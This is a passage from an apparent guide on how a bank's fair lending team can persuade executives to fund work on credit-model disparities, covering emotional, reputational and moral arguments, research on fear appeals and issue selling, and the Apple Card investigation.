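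In *When does anger boost status?*, Gaertig, Barasch and colleagues (2020) ran seven studies with 4,027 participants and found that showing anger often lowers a person's status, though earlier research had suggested that it raises it. Showing anger is therefore a risk for a team whose advice the executive is free to decline, because the team depends heavily on the executive's respect.

### Whether these appeals manipulate

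An executive could object that the fair lending team's job is to measure disparities and give advice, and that it shouldn't use guilt to get money the evidence doesn't justify. This objection is stronger at a lender with a firewall that lets only the second line see applicants' race, because the executive may have no way to check whether the person in the story is typical.

The best reply is that feelings can be a response to relevant facts. The break-even calculation leaves out what a loan is worth to the 160 applicants, which a story can convey. The executive's current view also involves emotion, such as fear of missing a profit target, yet hardly anyone would call it manipulative to show an executive a chart of falling profits.

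This reply defends the use of emotion in general, but some emotional appeals really are manipulative. A reasonable way to tell is to ask whether the appeal would stop working if the listener understood how it was made. A team can apply this idea by checking an appeal against three conditions:

- **The story is accurate and typical.** The applicant is real, the alternative model would approve her, and she resembles the others it would add.
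- **The statistics come with it.** These include the costs and the people who would be worse off.
- **The speaker could disclose the method.** The team could tell the executive how it chose the story, and why it is telling it, without embarrassment.

The easiest way to meet the last condition is to choose at random. The team can number the files of the applicants whom the alternative would add and draw three, or let the executive pick the numbers. If the stories drawn are dull, the typical story probably is too.

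The grandmother question does well on disclosure because anyone can see what the speaker is trying to do. It falls short on the other two conditions unless someone has explained what "this" is and what changing it would cost. It works best at the end of a discussion of the facts.

An honest team may lose some arguments that a less scrupulous one would win. Nahar and colleagues got their results with stories they had designed to be extreme, and Small and colleagues found that statistics weakened an appeal about a single child. But the team will be back next year with another request, and an executive who catches it slanting one story has good reason to doubt its measurements as well.

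### Rewriting a weak appeal

Suppose the head of the bank's fair lending team is tempted to say this:

> "Our racist model is throwing grandmothers out of their homes. If you turn this down, how will you sleep at night?"

Nearly everything in this appeal is wrong. The model rejects loan applications but doesn't evict anyone, and the grandmothers are made up. An adverse impact ratio (AIR) of 0.70 shows a disparity, but not that the disparity is unlawful or intended. The executive will probably spend the rest of the meeting denying the accusation, as the executive in Duran and colleagues' study did.

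Using the figures from the worked example, the team could say this instead:

> "Our current model turned down a woman who wanted to borrow $30,000 to replace her roof. She has a steady income and has never missed a mortgage payment. The alternative model would have approved her. I drew her file at random from the applicants it would add, and I've changed a few details to protect her privacy. Overall, the alternative would approve about 160 more Black applicants a year. It would also approve five fewer of every thousand white applicants, and some of the new borrowers will default. The request costs $2.1 million a year, and we can't tell from our estimate of the legal risk whether it pays for itself. I'm telling you about her because it's easy to forget the people behind the ratio. If she asked us why we kept the old model, what would you want us to say?"

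In this version, the team still asks the executive to imagine explaining the decision, but to someone with a stake in the answer. The executive may have a good answer, for instance that too many of the new borrowers would default and lose their houses. If so, the team has learned what a better alternative would have to fix.

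## Appealing to reputation

A reputational appeal relies on an executive's reluctance to have a decision reported in the news. The applicant with the leaking roof will probably never ask the bank why it kept its old model, but a reporter might, and the executive may not want to see their answer in a newspaper even if it satisfies their own conscience. The appeal can therefore persuade someone who wasn't moved by the applicant's story. Its drawback is that it directs attention to the bank's image, which the bank can often improve without approving any more loans.

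### Whose opinion the executive fears losing

A warning that the model "could look bad" is too vague, because the press, customers, regulators and other firms learn different things about a bank and can do different things to it. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people about what had persuaded their companies to make responsible AI a higher priority. Between them, the interviewees mentioned all four audiences.

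Reporters need stories that readers can follow quickly. Approval rates of 60 percent and 42 percent are easier to fit in a headline than an argument about how much accuracy a lender can reasonably give up. But reporters usually can't see those rates unless somebody leaks them or sues.

Customers can take their business elsewhere. Thirteen of the 16 interviewees brought them up, and one who worked at a bank said that if a bank damages its brand, people "will not trust you as much". The team can put a rough figure on this. In the worked example, the request cost $2.1 million a year and reduced the expected cost of a violation by $1.6 million, so it fell $0.5 million short. If a violation would also drive customers away, the lost business needed to close the gap is:

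$0.5 million ÷ 8% = $6.25 million

That is 2,500 customers worth $2,500 each to the bank. The bank's marketing staff can probably say whether a loss of that size is plausible.

Regulators form much of their opinion in private, because fair lending supervision is confidential. A bank may hope that examiners will trust it more if it finds its own problems. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees argued that companies that don't act voluntarily will face stricter rules, which could demand more than the voluntary work. This argument is good for an industry association but weak for a single bank, because one bank's behavior will hardly affect what legislators do.

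The opinion of peers matters partly because executives look to other firms to judge what is normal. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 230 civil rights organizations, held private discussions with technology and finance companies about bias in their products. According to its *Civil Rights Dialogues for a More Responsible Tech Sector*, companies wanted to know how others were handling the same problems, and knowing that similar companies had already joined helped them decide to take part.

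Seven of Wang and colleagues' interviewees said that publicity about companies that had mistreated or dismissed their responsible AI teams gave rivals a reason to set themselves apart. Another interviewee pointed out that nobody agrees on how much responsibility is enough, so a company can look responsible without doing much.

An executive's concern for their own reputation can conflict with protecting the bank's. One interviewee said that executives worry about "personal brand risk" as well as the risk to the company. An executive who expects to leave next year may care little about a scandal that will break later, and one who wants to protect their own name may make sure that nobody records who approved the model.

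Appeals to an executive's personal reputation can easily turn into threats. The team can fairly point out that the executive's signature will be on the approval, but hinting that the executive's name might reach a reporter is effectively blackmail, and no executive would trust the team's advice afterwards.

### How much bad press seems to matter

Wang and colleagues spoke to people from 13 companies between July and September 2023. Ten were scientists or engineers, two worked on products and four were managers or executives. All of them described bad press as a major reason for companies to act. Good press seemed to matter far less, which is plausible because a model that treats people fairly is rarely news. The only notable exception was an organization that had won a public ethics award and wanted to live up to it.

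Agreement among all 16 is striking, but the interviews can't show how often a warning of bad press works, because the researchers set out to learn from past successes and didn't collect cases in which an executive dismissed the warning. They also recruited participants through their own networks and social media, which probably favored people already committed to the subject.

The interviews are also more than three years old, and several interviewees were describing conditions at the time. Ten said that public concern about biased AI had made it easier to win support at their companies, though one thought the subject was already becoming less fashionable. Another said that generative AI had made more people aware of the risks but had "mostly pushed the innovation impulse". Since then, the federal government has turned against disparate impact liability, so an executive in 2026 may also fear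 criticism for doing too much about fairness.

More recent publications are less current than their dates suggest. The Leadership Conference published its paper in 2025, but it held the discussions between July 2021 and March 2023, before Wang and colleagues' interviews. The paper supports their findings on motives. News stories gave the coalition's invitations "relevancy and urgency", and learning what not to do was one of companies' most common interests. But companies that were willing to talk often weren't ready to change. Follow-up was slow in many cases, and the participants usually couldn't change the company on their own.

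The studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed suggest that the role of bad press has changed. In early studies, developers often tested for fairness only after a public incident, and some companies told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful biases. Studies after 2023 describe more routine testing, so a company may no longer need a scandal to start testing. None of these studies measures how much a warning about bad press influences budget decisions today.

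Lenders may differ from the companies in these studies. The staff Black and colleagues interviewed worried mostly about regulatory examinations, so lenders have probably cared more about what regulators think of them than about what reporters think, at least until the recent federal retreat.

### Other firms' failures as arguments

Six of Wang and colleagues' interviewees found it useful to keep a list of public failures at other companies. One said that "the most effective thing was pointing to failures of other companies". A few mentioned the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused harm.

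All six worked at companies with more than 50,000 employees, and none of the eight people from smaller companies made the point. The numbers are too small to prove anything, but large companies may well see themselves as more likely targets for the press.

An executive who trusts the bank's modelers may struggle to imagine them making a serious mistake. An example of such a mistake at another lender helps because that lender presumably trusted its modelers too. One interviewee used such "cautionary tales" to show colleagues that things can go wrong even when a company thinks it has them under control.

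A list of lenders whose failures made the news doesn't show how common such failures are. If 200 lenders use similar models and two have appeared in the news, the list will include only those two. If the team doesn't know how many lenders use such models, it should tell the executive, who will otherwise tend to overestimate the likelihood of trouble.

Colleagues may also not see what another firm's failure has to do with them. When Nahar and colleagues asked one data scientist about possible concerns with a project, the data scientist immediately replied that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". So the team should choose a case that resembles the bank's in the product, the law or the alleged mistake, and say how it differs.

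Settlements are often better than news stories for appealing to reputation, since they usually set out the allegations, the payment and the changes the firm must make. The lawyer whose fair lending team kept citing new settlements told Black and colleagues that the team would announce one by saying, "we're doing pretty well in this, but we need to raise the bar".

The lawyer's colleagues cleverly gave the bank credit for its past work and attributed the request to a change outside the bank, so they didn't imply that the old work fell short.

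The team can also check whether each allegation in a settlement applies to the bank. Using Massachusetts's settlement with the student lender Earnest, for example, it could check whether the bank has tested every model, whether any model input is an average for a group the applicant belongs to, and whether the compliance officer has received every certificate the bank's policy requires. If the bank passes all three checks, the settlement is a weak argument for a bigger budget.

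Three of Wang and colleagues' interviewees recommended combining a number with a story about what users experience. Most interviewees who discussed measurement found the number harder to produce. A fair lending team usually has the opposite problem, because it has an adverse impact ratio (AIR) and little else that a layperson would remember. The team can use another lender's settlement as the story, but this gives the executive no information about the bank's own applicants.

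A company's own annual report may also support an appeal to reputation. In the report it filed in August 2019, Microsoft warned investors that if its AI products proved controversial because of their effects on human rights, privacy or employment, "we may experience brand or reputational harm". The annual reports of Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and IBM mentioned no harm from AI at that time, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). If a bank has published a similar warning, its executives can't easily call the risk far-fetched. Still, companies word these warnings broadly, and Microsoft's was about harm to the company itself.

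### What research on fear appeals found

A warning about bad press is a fear appeal, which psychologists have studied since at least the 1950s, mostly in public health. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined experiments from 127 articles, covering 27,372 participants. The experiments compared people who received a frightening message with those who received a less frightening one or none.

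On average, the frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behavior 0.29 standard deviations further toward what the messages recommended (d = 0.29, 95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). If one person from each group were paired at random, the person who got the frightening message would be the more persuaded about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the messages had no effect.

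Some kinds of message did better than others:

| Kind of message | Effect (d) | Number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Assured people that they could act or that acting would help | 0.43 | 92 |
| Gave no such assurance | 0.21 | 154 |
| Recommended a one-time action, such as a vaccination | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommended a repeated action, such as exercise | 0.21 | 166 |
| Stressed both the severity of the threat and people's exposure to it | 0.39 | 78 |
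| Stressed neither | 0.12 | 17 |

Messages that included a feasible remedy had about twice the effect of those that didn't. If the team says only that the model could embarrass the bank, it worries the executive without offering a solution. The team should add that it has found an alternative that the bank could install in four months and that would raise the AIR from 0.70 to 0.84.

The results for one-time actions suggest asking the executive to approve a specific switch by a specific date, rather than to "take fairness more seriously," which requires effort with no end point.

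Messages that depicted high levels of fear don't seem to work better than moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05). This comparison rests on only 21 samples, and the confidence interval runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so extra fear could do moderate harm or moderate good. A team with a sober warning therefore has no good reason to make it scarier.

Researchers still disagree about fear appeals. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which they backfired, but *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes critics who argue that they trigger defensive reactions and very rarely work. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarizes three such reactions that the psychologists Janis and Feshbach identified in 1953: people stop paying attention, turn on the person warning them, or forget or deny the threat. The executive in Duran and colleagues' study who heard a business case as an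 accusation of racism may have had the second reaction.

Changing what people think is also easier than changing what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favorable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behavior, and its fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine. Similarly, an executive who agrees that the model is a worry may still not fund the fairness work.

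These experiments differ greatly from a bank's budget decision. Most concerned health, and researchers generally asked people to change their own behavior. Smokers who quit protect their own lungs, while an executive would be spending the bank's money to protect the bank, perhaps from something that happens after the executive has left. Tannenbaum and colleagues also compared separate studies, so the messages with remedies may have differed from the others in other ways. The research is a reasonable guide to wording a warning, but it can't predict whether an executive will fund the work.

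Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, advised against relying on fear alone, according to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015). She thought teaching people the skills they need to change would probably work better in most situations.

### How the fear of exposure backfires

An executive who fears exposure can either fix the problem or make it harder to see. Hiding it is often cheaper.

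Some companies keep their RAI work quiet to protect their reputation. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees worked at a social media company that was too scared to talk about its RAI work publicly or to introduce anything that would make it visible, because journalists might criticize it as inadequate. That fear may have been reasonable, but it ruled out improvements that users would have noticed. A bank might similarly refuse to tell rejected applicants how to appeal, in case this drew attention to the rejections.

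Another interviewee suggested that executives may hold back because they don't want to set a precedent that others will hold them to. If a bank announces an AIR target of 0.90 and misses it, reporters can easily show that it failed.

A firm can also choose not to measure, which leaves no ratio to leak. One interviewee said that companies were unsure "whether the act of engaging in the work itself might be creating risk". Examiners' expectations have long limited such avoidance at lenders, at least for race and sex, but much less for traits such as disability. A team that emphasizes how shocking the results of a disability test might be could therefore persuade the executive never to run one.

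The team's best reply is the Earnest case, which suggests that a lender can also get into trouble over a number it doesn't have.

Executives may also fear a lawsuit they would win. The same interviewee said that press coverage makes lawsuits more likely, including weak ones. Even a weak lawsuit may reach discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents, and this "could lead to embarrassing things being uncovered". This is one person's account, and it doesn't show how often discovery embarrasses a company. But this fear could lead an executive either to fix a problem early or to tell staff to write less down.

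### When the warning becomes evidence

Suppose the head of the fair lending team is frustrated and sends this email:

> "We are breaking the law, and the press will crucify us when they find out."

If the executive declines and a borrower later sues, the borrower's lawyer may obtain the email and read it to a jury. It will look like an admission, even if the bank has a sound business justification or the team is wrong about the law. The email also doesn't mention the AIR, the alternative model or the cost, so it gives the executive little to act on.

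A factual memo can also become evidence. If it records that the team found an alternative with an AIR of 0.84 and that the executive turned it down, a borrower's lawyer will want to use the memo against the bank. But the memo will also record the $1.2 million a year in lost profit, which could support the bank's defense. Without records, a bank would struggle to show that it had looked for an alternative.

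The team should therefore ask the bank's lawyers to check a serious warning before sending it. The lawyers' job here is to get the law right, for example by correcting a claim about which statute applies or replacing "illegal" with a description of what the tests found. If a lawyer wants to remove an accurate test result because it looks bad, the team should object, since the executive would then be deciding without it.

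Copying a lawyer on every email doesn't solve the problem either. American law generally lets a company keep its requests for legal advice confidential, but not the facts behind them, so sending the AIR of 0.70 to a lawyer doesn't make it confidential. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) does protect the results of some self-tests if the lender is correcting the problems they revealed, and the lawyers can say whether a particular test qualifies.

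### The Apple Card

Reputational damage and legal liability don't always go together. In August 2019, Apple and Goldman Sachs launched a credit card, the Apple Card. Advertisements said Apple had created it, "not a bank", but Goldman's bank decided who got credit and how much.

That November a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the card had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, even though they filed joint tax returns. He called this sex discrimination and said a customer service agent couldn't explain the algorithm. One of Apple's co-founders replied that he too had received a much better offer than his wife.

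Within days, Goldman raised both women's limits to match their husbands' and dropped a rule that had made new cardholders wait six months before appealing their limits.

The New York State Department of Financial Services interviewed people who had complained, read several thousand pages of records and analyzed decisions on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, either deliberate or through disparate impact. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had received similar results.

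Goldman could also explain its decision on each person who had complained to the department. Many couples believed that sharing their finances entitled them to equal terms, but the spouses' credit histories differed. In some cases, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage.

The accusation was public for 16 months before the regulator rejected it. A fairer model might not have prevented it, because people were angry about a result that nobody could explain to them. The regulator criticized the companies for this lack of transparency and for making customers wait to appeal. It noted that the law required lenders to explain refusals but not low credit limits. It also mentioned pressure on the bank to launch by a particular date.

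The remedy for the reputational threat from the Apple Card was mostly better customer service, so the case is the wrong example for a team seeking money for a model search. The companies later published an explanation of how they set credit terms and started a program to help rejected applicants qualify, in which more than 70,000 people enrolled.

The regulator compared people with equivalent credit characteristics, so its finding doesn't mean that women and men had equal access to credit. It warned in its report that income and credit history can themselves reflect past discrimination. In American Banker's *Goldman didn’t discriminate with Apple Card, N.Y. regulator says*, Linda Lacewell, the head of the department, called the inquiry "a reminder of disparities in access to credit".

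The case also suggests that a bank that acts only to avoid bad press may help its best-connected customers first. Most of the people who complained had previously had little trouble getting credit. Of the two women whose limits Goldman raised within days, one was married to a technology entrepreneur and the other to a co-founder of Apple. People with the worst access to credit can seldom draw that much attention to their complaints.

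In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) penalized Apple and Goldman for problems with the card other than discrimination. It found that Goldman had misled customers about Apple's monthly installment plan and refunds. According to the CFPB's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA*, the agency ordered Goldman to pay a $45 million penalty and $19.8 million to customers, and Apple to pay a $25 million penalty.

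The companies had also mishandled customers' disputes over charges. FX News Group's *CFPB orders Apple and Goldman Sachs to pay over $89M* reports that they launched the card even though outside firms had warned Goldman that the system for handling disputes wasn't ready. The regulator included those warnings in its account of what the companies did wrong. An executive who ranked the card's problems by the anger on Twitter would have put the discrimination claim first, but the disputes system was among the problems that led to the penalties.

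### A sample warning

A good warning describes the threat, how likely it is, what the bank can do about it and what that would cost. Using the invented figures from the worked example, the head of the fair lending team could send the executive this memo after the bank's lawyers had checked it:

> "Our home equity model approves Black applicants at 70 percent of the rate for white applicants. We have found an alternative that would raise this to 84 percent. If we keep the current model, a borrower, a regulator or a reporter could ask us why. We know of no complaint about it, but we roughly estimate a 12 percent chance each year that it will lead to a costly legal claim, which would probably become public. We think the alternative would lower that chance to about 4 percent, though we have little data behind either figure. I recommend that we switch by June 30, since the modelers say they need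 four months. People could still criticize the remaining gap, but we could show them what we had done to reduce it. The change would cost $2.1 million a year, including $1.2 million in lost profit. We estimate that the lower legal risk would offset about $1.6 million of that. If you decide to keep the current model, please give me the business reason so that we can record it accurately."

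## Choosing the argument, the speaker and the moment

That memo opens with an approval ratio, comes from the head of the fair lending team, and reaches the executive whenever the lawyers finish checking it. The team could instead open with the bank's values, ask a modeler or a lawyer to make the case, or wait until the bank is about to rebuild the model. Management researchers have studied choices like these for more than thirty years, but mostly for requests that a manager could refuse without legal risk, so a bank has to adapt their findings.

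### How employees sell an issue

Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford set out a theory of issue selling in 1993. They reasoned that no issue is inherently important to a company. Employees make competing claims about what matters, and those claims partly determine which projects go ahead.

In 2001 they and two colleagues published a study of a nonprofit hospital, summarized in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization*. They asked 42 midlevel managers about times they had tried to get top managers to attend to something, such as an outdated practice or the need for a bigger budget. The managers gave 82 accounts, some of successes and some of failures.

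The managers worked on how they presented the issue, for example by writing a business plan or connecting the issue to a goal the hospital already had. They also recruited peers and superiors as allies. They considered whether to use a formal channel, how much to learn before raising the issue, and when to keep pushing.

The managers who succeeded tended to be cautious. They broke a complicated issue into parts, presented them one at a time, and toned down ideas that might sound radical. They also knew how top managers liked data presented and which kinds they used.

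The bank's team can easily copy the first of these habits. It is requesting a search, which costs $0.9 million a year, and a switch, which costs $1.2 million a year in lost profit. The executive has much weaker grounds for refusing the search, so the team could ask for that first. It should say at the start that it may ask for a switch later, since an executive who finds this out halfway through will feel tricked.

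Understatement is riskier for a fair lending team than for a hospital manager. A hospital manager who undersells a new practice may just get less of it adopted, but a fair lending team that plays down a disparity that could be unlawful is failing at its job. A borrower's lawyer may also find the understated version in the bank's files later. The team can make modest requests, but it has to report the test results in full.

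The hospital study covers one organization and relies on managers' accounts of their own past efforts, so some of them probably credited their successes to skill and blamed their failures on circumstances. It is a good source of ideas about what to try, but it doesn't show how much any tactic improves the odds of success.

Ashford later gave similar advice with another researcher, James Detert. Their list in University of Michigan News' *Seven steps to selling your idea to the boss* includes keeping passion from turning into anger and proposing a specific fix along with the problem. Ashford said that managers who used these tactics did better than those who didn't. Even if so, the tactics may not be the reason, because a manager whom the boss already trusts can also more easily wait for the right moment and find allies.

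A team can also get better at making its case. *Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time* describes a group at a high-tech manufacturer that spent six years trying to bring environmental concerns into the design of new manufacturing processes. The group changed its approach as it learned from earlier attempts, and it gradually built assets it could use in later ones. The bank's team may gain more from a small search that goes well this year than from a large request that the executive refuses.

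### Money, morals or the law

Packaging includes the choice of argument. The head of the bank's team could make the same request in any of these ways:

- **Economic:** "The change would cost $2.1 million a year, and we estimate that it would save about $1.6 million in expected legal losses."
- **Moral:** "We promised to serve homeowners whom other banks overlook. Our model turns away about 160 Black applicants a year whom a slightly less accurate one would approve."
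- **Legal:** "The Fair Housing Act covers this model. If a borrower sues, we may have to explain why we didn't use the alternative."

Employees often make the economic argument for an issue even when money isn't why they care about it. Sonenshein showed this in an experiment with MBA students (*Crafting social issues at work*, 2006), which Conner describes in *From the Bottom Line of Our Hearts* (2007). Each student chose a social issue that mattered to them and privately explained why. Half then read about a company that embraced social responsibility, and half about one that avoided it. Each student then wrote a memo urging a boss, a peer or a subordinate at that company to care about the issue.

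The students gave more economic reasons and fewer moral ones in the memos than in their private statements. The change was larger when they wrote to a boss or to the company that avoided social responsibility. Rice Business' *How Employees Shape The Companies That Help Reshape Society* gives the example of a human resources manager who wants a diverse workforce in order to redress past discrimination, but tells her superiors that it would attract new customers.

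The experiment recorded what the students wrote in their memos, but not whether the memos would have persuaded anyone. It therefore can't support what Sonenshein told Conner, that people who address their audience's concerns can "bring about change, even in inhospitable contexts".

Sonenshein later worked on a set of studies that did look at persuasion. Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019), in *The money or the morals?*, concluded that moral language works better than economic language when the employee connects it to the company's values or mission. The American Psychological Association's summary, *Advocating for social issues at work more likely to succeed linking morality* (2019), describes the four studies:

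| Participants | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 141 working adults | Recalled raising a social issue with management | Moral arguments that fit the company's values did best |
| 88 pairs of employees and managers | Employees described their wording; managers rated how persuasive they were and how the company responded | Moral arguments that fit did best; economic arguments did less well |
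| 170 adults | Imagined supervising an employee who proposed a green technology at a manufacturer | Economic arguments beat moral ones |
| 305 pairs of employees and managers | Recalled an attempt; managers reported what they had spent and whether refusing would have made them feel guilty | Moral language did better when it fit the company's values |

In these results, managers' support depends a lot on how well the issue fits the company's business. A water utility's managers are more likely to back a clean-water campaign than a paper mill's are, according to Rice Business' *How To Get Company Buy In For Your Cause*. Mayer thought that moral language without a link to the company's values might even backfire by drawing attention to how little the issue has to do with the company's main business.

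A bank is closer to the water utility here. Its home equity business exists to lend to homeowners, and the team is asking it to lend to more of them. An engineer at a social media company who is worried about whose videos get recommended has to work harder to connect that concern to the company's purpose. But the request has to fit values that the bank's executives actually hold, and a slogan on the website doesn't prove that they hold them.

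Mayer and colleagues also tested whether fitting moral language works because it inspires managers to help others or because managers expect to feel guilty if they refuse. The data supported the guilt explanation. The lawyer's grandmother question in Black and colleagues' study relies on a similar feeling, so this result is probably the nearest thing to evidence that such questions can work. It also suggests that the team should remind the executive of a commitment the bank has already made, rather than try to inspire them with a new one.

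### How far to trust the moral argument

The three surveys and the experiment gave conflicting results on whether moral or economic arguments work better. The researchers controlled what people read only in the experiment. Mayer plausibly suggested that its participants, who were only imagining the decision, answered with the bottom line in mind because they believed managers ought to think that way. The surveys have the advantage of covering real requests, and in two of them managers' own reports provided a check on the employees'.

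However, Sonenshein's earlier experiment supports another explanation for the survey results. The MBA students used less moral language when they wrote to a company that seemed uninterested. If employees do the same at work, they will mostly make moral arguments to managers who are already sympathetic and more likely to say yes whatever the wording. The link between moral language and success would then come more from the choice of audience than from the language itself.

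The surveys also depend on memory, and a manager who funded a good cause may prefer to remember being persuaded by principle rather than by a sales forecast. Fewer than half of the 141 adults in the first survey had ever raised a social issue with management, so its main result comes from perhaps 70 people.

The effect may not be large either. A chart in the slides for a talk by Mayer (2016) compares how effective employees were when they used more or less moral language. Its axis runs only from 5 to 6, so any difference it shows is at most one point.

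Less is known about the executives a fair lending team most needs to persuade, those with no particular feeling for the moral side of an issue. Wickert and de Bakker point out in *How to create momentum for social change in organizations?* that researchers have paid little attention to people who sell social issues to such managers. The results of Mayer and colleagues' surveys may not carry over to these executives.

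Moral language seems to be less of a handicap than many employees assume, provided the executive already holds the value it appeals to. There is no good evidence that it works better than a business case with an executive who doesn't hold that value.

None of these studies tested the legal argument, and the best evidence for it is indirect. In their review, Deng, Balayn and colleagues found that invoking regulation seemed especially effective at companies with established compliance departments, which any large bank has. The legal argument also makes it harder for the executive to treat the request as charity. But an executive who hears it may ask for only the legal minimum. If the bank's counsel replies that 50 candidate models are enough, the team loses its argument for testing 5,000.

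### What business wording may cost later

A team still has good reason to lead with money. The executive has to defend the decision to people who will ask about cost, and an estimate from the team helps with that. Business wording is also less likely to sound like an accusation, although the executive in Duran and colleagues' study took a presentation about customers as one.

The main objection is that a commitment the team wins with a calculation may end when the calculation changes. A bank that funds the search only because it expects an examination has a reason to cancel it once examiners lose interest in disparate impact. By then, the team will have spent years teaching the executive that fairness work is worth doing only when it benefits the bank.

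Sonenshein acknowledged to Conner that a company may not recognize the real reasons for what it does, and that employees may feel anxious about saying one thing in public while believing another. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues heard similar worries about compromise in their interviews with people doing fairness work.

However, a practice can continue after the argument for it stops persuading people. Once the bank's written procedure requires a search before every launch, someone has to propose removing that requirement to end the searches, and few managers will want their name on the proposal. None of these studies followed commitments long enough to show whether those that employees won with financial arguments ended sooner.

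Even if the financial case persuades the executives, the team can protect itself with little effort by also listing the legal duty and the number of applicants affected as reasons in the decision memo. A future executive who wants to cut the search will then have to deal with those reasons too.

### People with a mandate and little standing

Much of the research on issue selling concerns employees who raise an issue because they care about it, whereas a fair lending team raises disparities because that is its job. Research on ethics and compliance officers suggests that having the job doesn't by itself give the team influence. Linda Treviño and colleagues interviewed these officers for *Legitimating the Legitimate* (2014) and found that they had to work to win acceptance from their coworkers, even though laws and regulators had given companies strong reasons to create the role.

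This matches what fair lending staff described. An executive can know exactly why the team exists and still see it as an obstacle to launching a model. Citing the mandate again is unlikely to change that view, since the executive never doubted the mandate.

Matthew Hall, Anette Mikes and Yuval Millo studied a closer case in *How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?* (2015), following risk managers at two British banks for five years. They focused on how the risk managers built personal connections with decision-makers and made and adapted their own tools. They argue that toolmaking was central to how these experts competed for decision-makers' attention.

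Two banks are a small sample, and executives already want to know about credit losses but may not want to know about fairness. The idea still suits a fair lending team. If the executive gets a monthly page showing approval rates, default rates and the AIR for each product, the team doesn't have to introduce the AIR in the meeting where it asks for $2.1 million. The executive will also have seen whether the ratio is getting worse.

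*Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) includes an account from a product manager at a technology company who built a similar system. The manager describes scoring models from 1 to 10 and giving a low score to any that came without a fairness analysis or an explanation of how the model worked. It helped that engineers "just don't like low scores". Others in the study warned that such numbers lose much of what fairness means, so a team that relies on a monthly ratio should also report what the ratio leaves out, such as traits the team can't test.

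### Who should speak

Listeners treat the same point differently depending on who makes it. The clearest example comes from engineers who build recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos, products or posts people see.

Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 of these engineers and researchers in 2022 for *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*. The interviewees worked at seven technology companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. All the companies had a fairness team and a legal team, and the interviewees got on much better with the legal team.

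Interviewees found the lawyers clear. One said that "if they said 'no,' then it is a clear 'no'", and that the lawyers explained the reasons and risks behind their decisions. The fairness teams' advice was harder to use. Interviewees sometimes didn't understand the vocabulary, and one described feedback as something "I agree with, but I cannot solve". Engineers usually agreed to remove a single feature when a fairness team suggested it, but they wanted a broader discussion of bigger requests.

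Lawyers also got involved at the beginning, when the engineers needed permission to use data. Fairness teams typically arrived after the model was running with real users, and sometimes commented on a design that the engineers had since changed. Several interviewees wanted the fairness teams to come earlier.

The lawyers in the study had an easier job than the fairness teams, so the study doesn't quite show that a fairness team should send a lawyer to speak for it. The lawyers mostly told engineers which data they couldn't use, an instruction engineers can follow without redesigning anything. The fairness teams were asking about results across thousands of groups of users, where nobody had a simple answer. They also lacked authority, since most interviewees could decide whether to act on their feedback.

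The study can't separate the effects of clarity, timing and authority, and its 11 interviewees were engineers rather than executives. Still, a fair lending team doesn't need a legal department's authority to say early on which model it wants the bank to change, by when, and why.

At some banks the firewall interferes with the last part, because it keeps modelers from learning what the tests found. The executive who approves the budget may be able to see those results, and if so, the team should give the executive the full explanation.

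The right speaker probably depends on the claim:

- **A claim about the law** is best from the bank's lawyer, because the executive will check it with the lawyer anyway. This works better for home equity loans than for personal loans, where the lawyer may say that the federal rule no longer requires the work, so the team should know the lawyer's opinion before the meeting.
- **A claim about accuracy or cost** is more believable from someone who would lose by it. If the head of modeling says that the bank can live with the alternative's accuracy, the executive can't dismiss this as the fairness team's opinion.
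- **A claim about the bank's values** may be best from a senior person. In Sonenshein's research, people with more power at work changed their reasons less when they spoke in public, so they can probably make a moral case more freely. He didn't test whether anyone finds them more convincing.

The team shouldn't, by default, leave the moral case to members of the group the model disadvantages. An engineer in Deng, Yildirim and colleagues' study said that, as a woman of color, she often felt uncomfortable lecturing everyone about fairness. Duran and colleagues described how listeners can use a speaker's identity to undermine the message.

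The head of the fair lending team should be present no matter who speaks. An ally may get the adverse impact ratio (AIR) wrong, and that mistake would do as much damage as anyone else's.

### When to ask

*Reading the wind* (Dutton, Ashford and colleagues, 1997) describes how middle managers judged whether the time was right to raise an issue. They most often mentioned top managers who were willing to listen and a supportive culture. A fair lending team can't always wait for a willing listener, because the lender may keep using a model with an adverse impact ratio of 0.70 to make decisions in the meantime. The team can more easily choose a time when agreeing would require less of executives.

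Some employees attach fairness work to something the company already does. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, who studied 23 people at 17 companies through interviews and workshops, call this "piggybacking". One participant, a data scientist, had written checklists to help product teams look for racial bias, but the company rejected them several times. Then a teammate suggested adding the checklist questions to the privacy assessment, a ten-question form that every team had to complete before launching a product.

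It worked, at least in that people filled in the questions. The data scientist no longer had to persuade anyone to do so, and employees from other teams began asking how they could work on fairness. A product manager at another large company also made small additions to its privacy process, explaining that nobody there needed convincing that privacy mattered.

But both of them eventually wanted a separate fairness process. The data scientist doubted that the arrangement could last and wanted leaders to provide more resources. The researchers warn that it may produce quick results that are mostly for show. The arrangement is also easier at a big company, which has established procedures to attach fairness work to. Everyone who described using the privacy process worked at a company with at least 25,000 employees.

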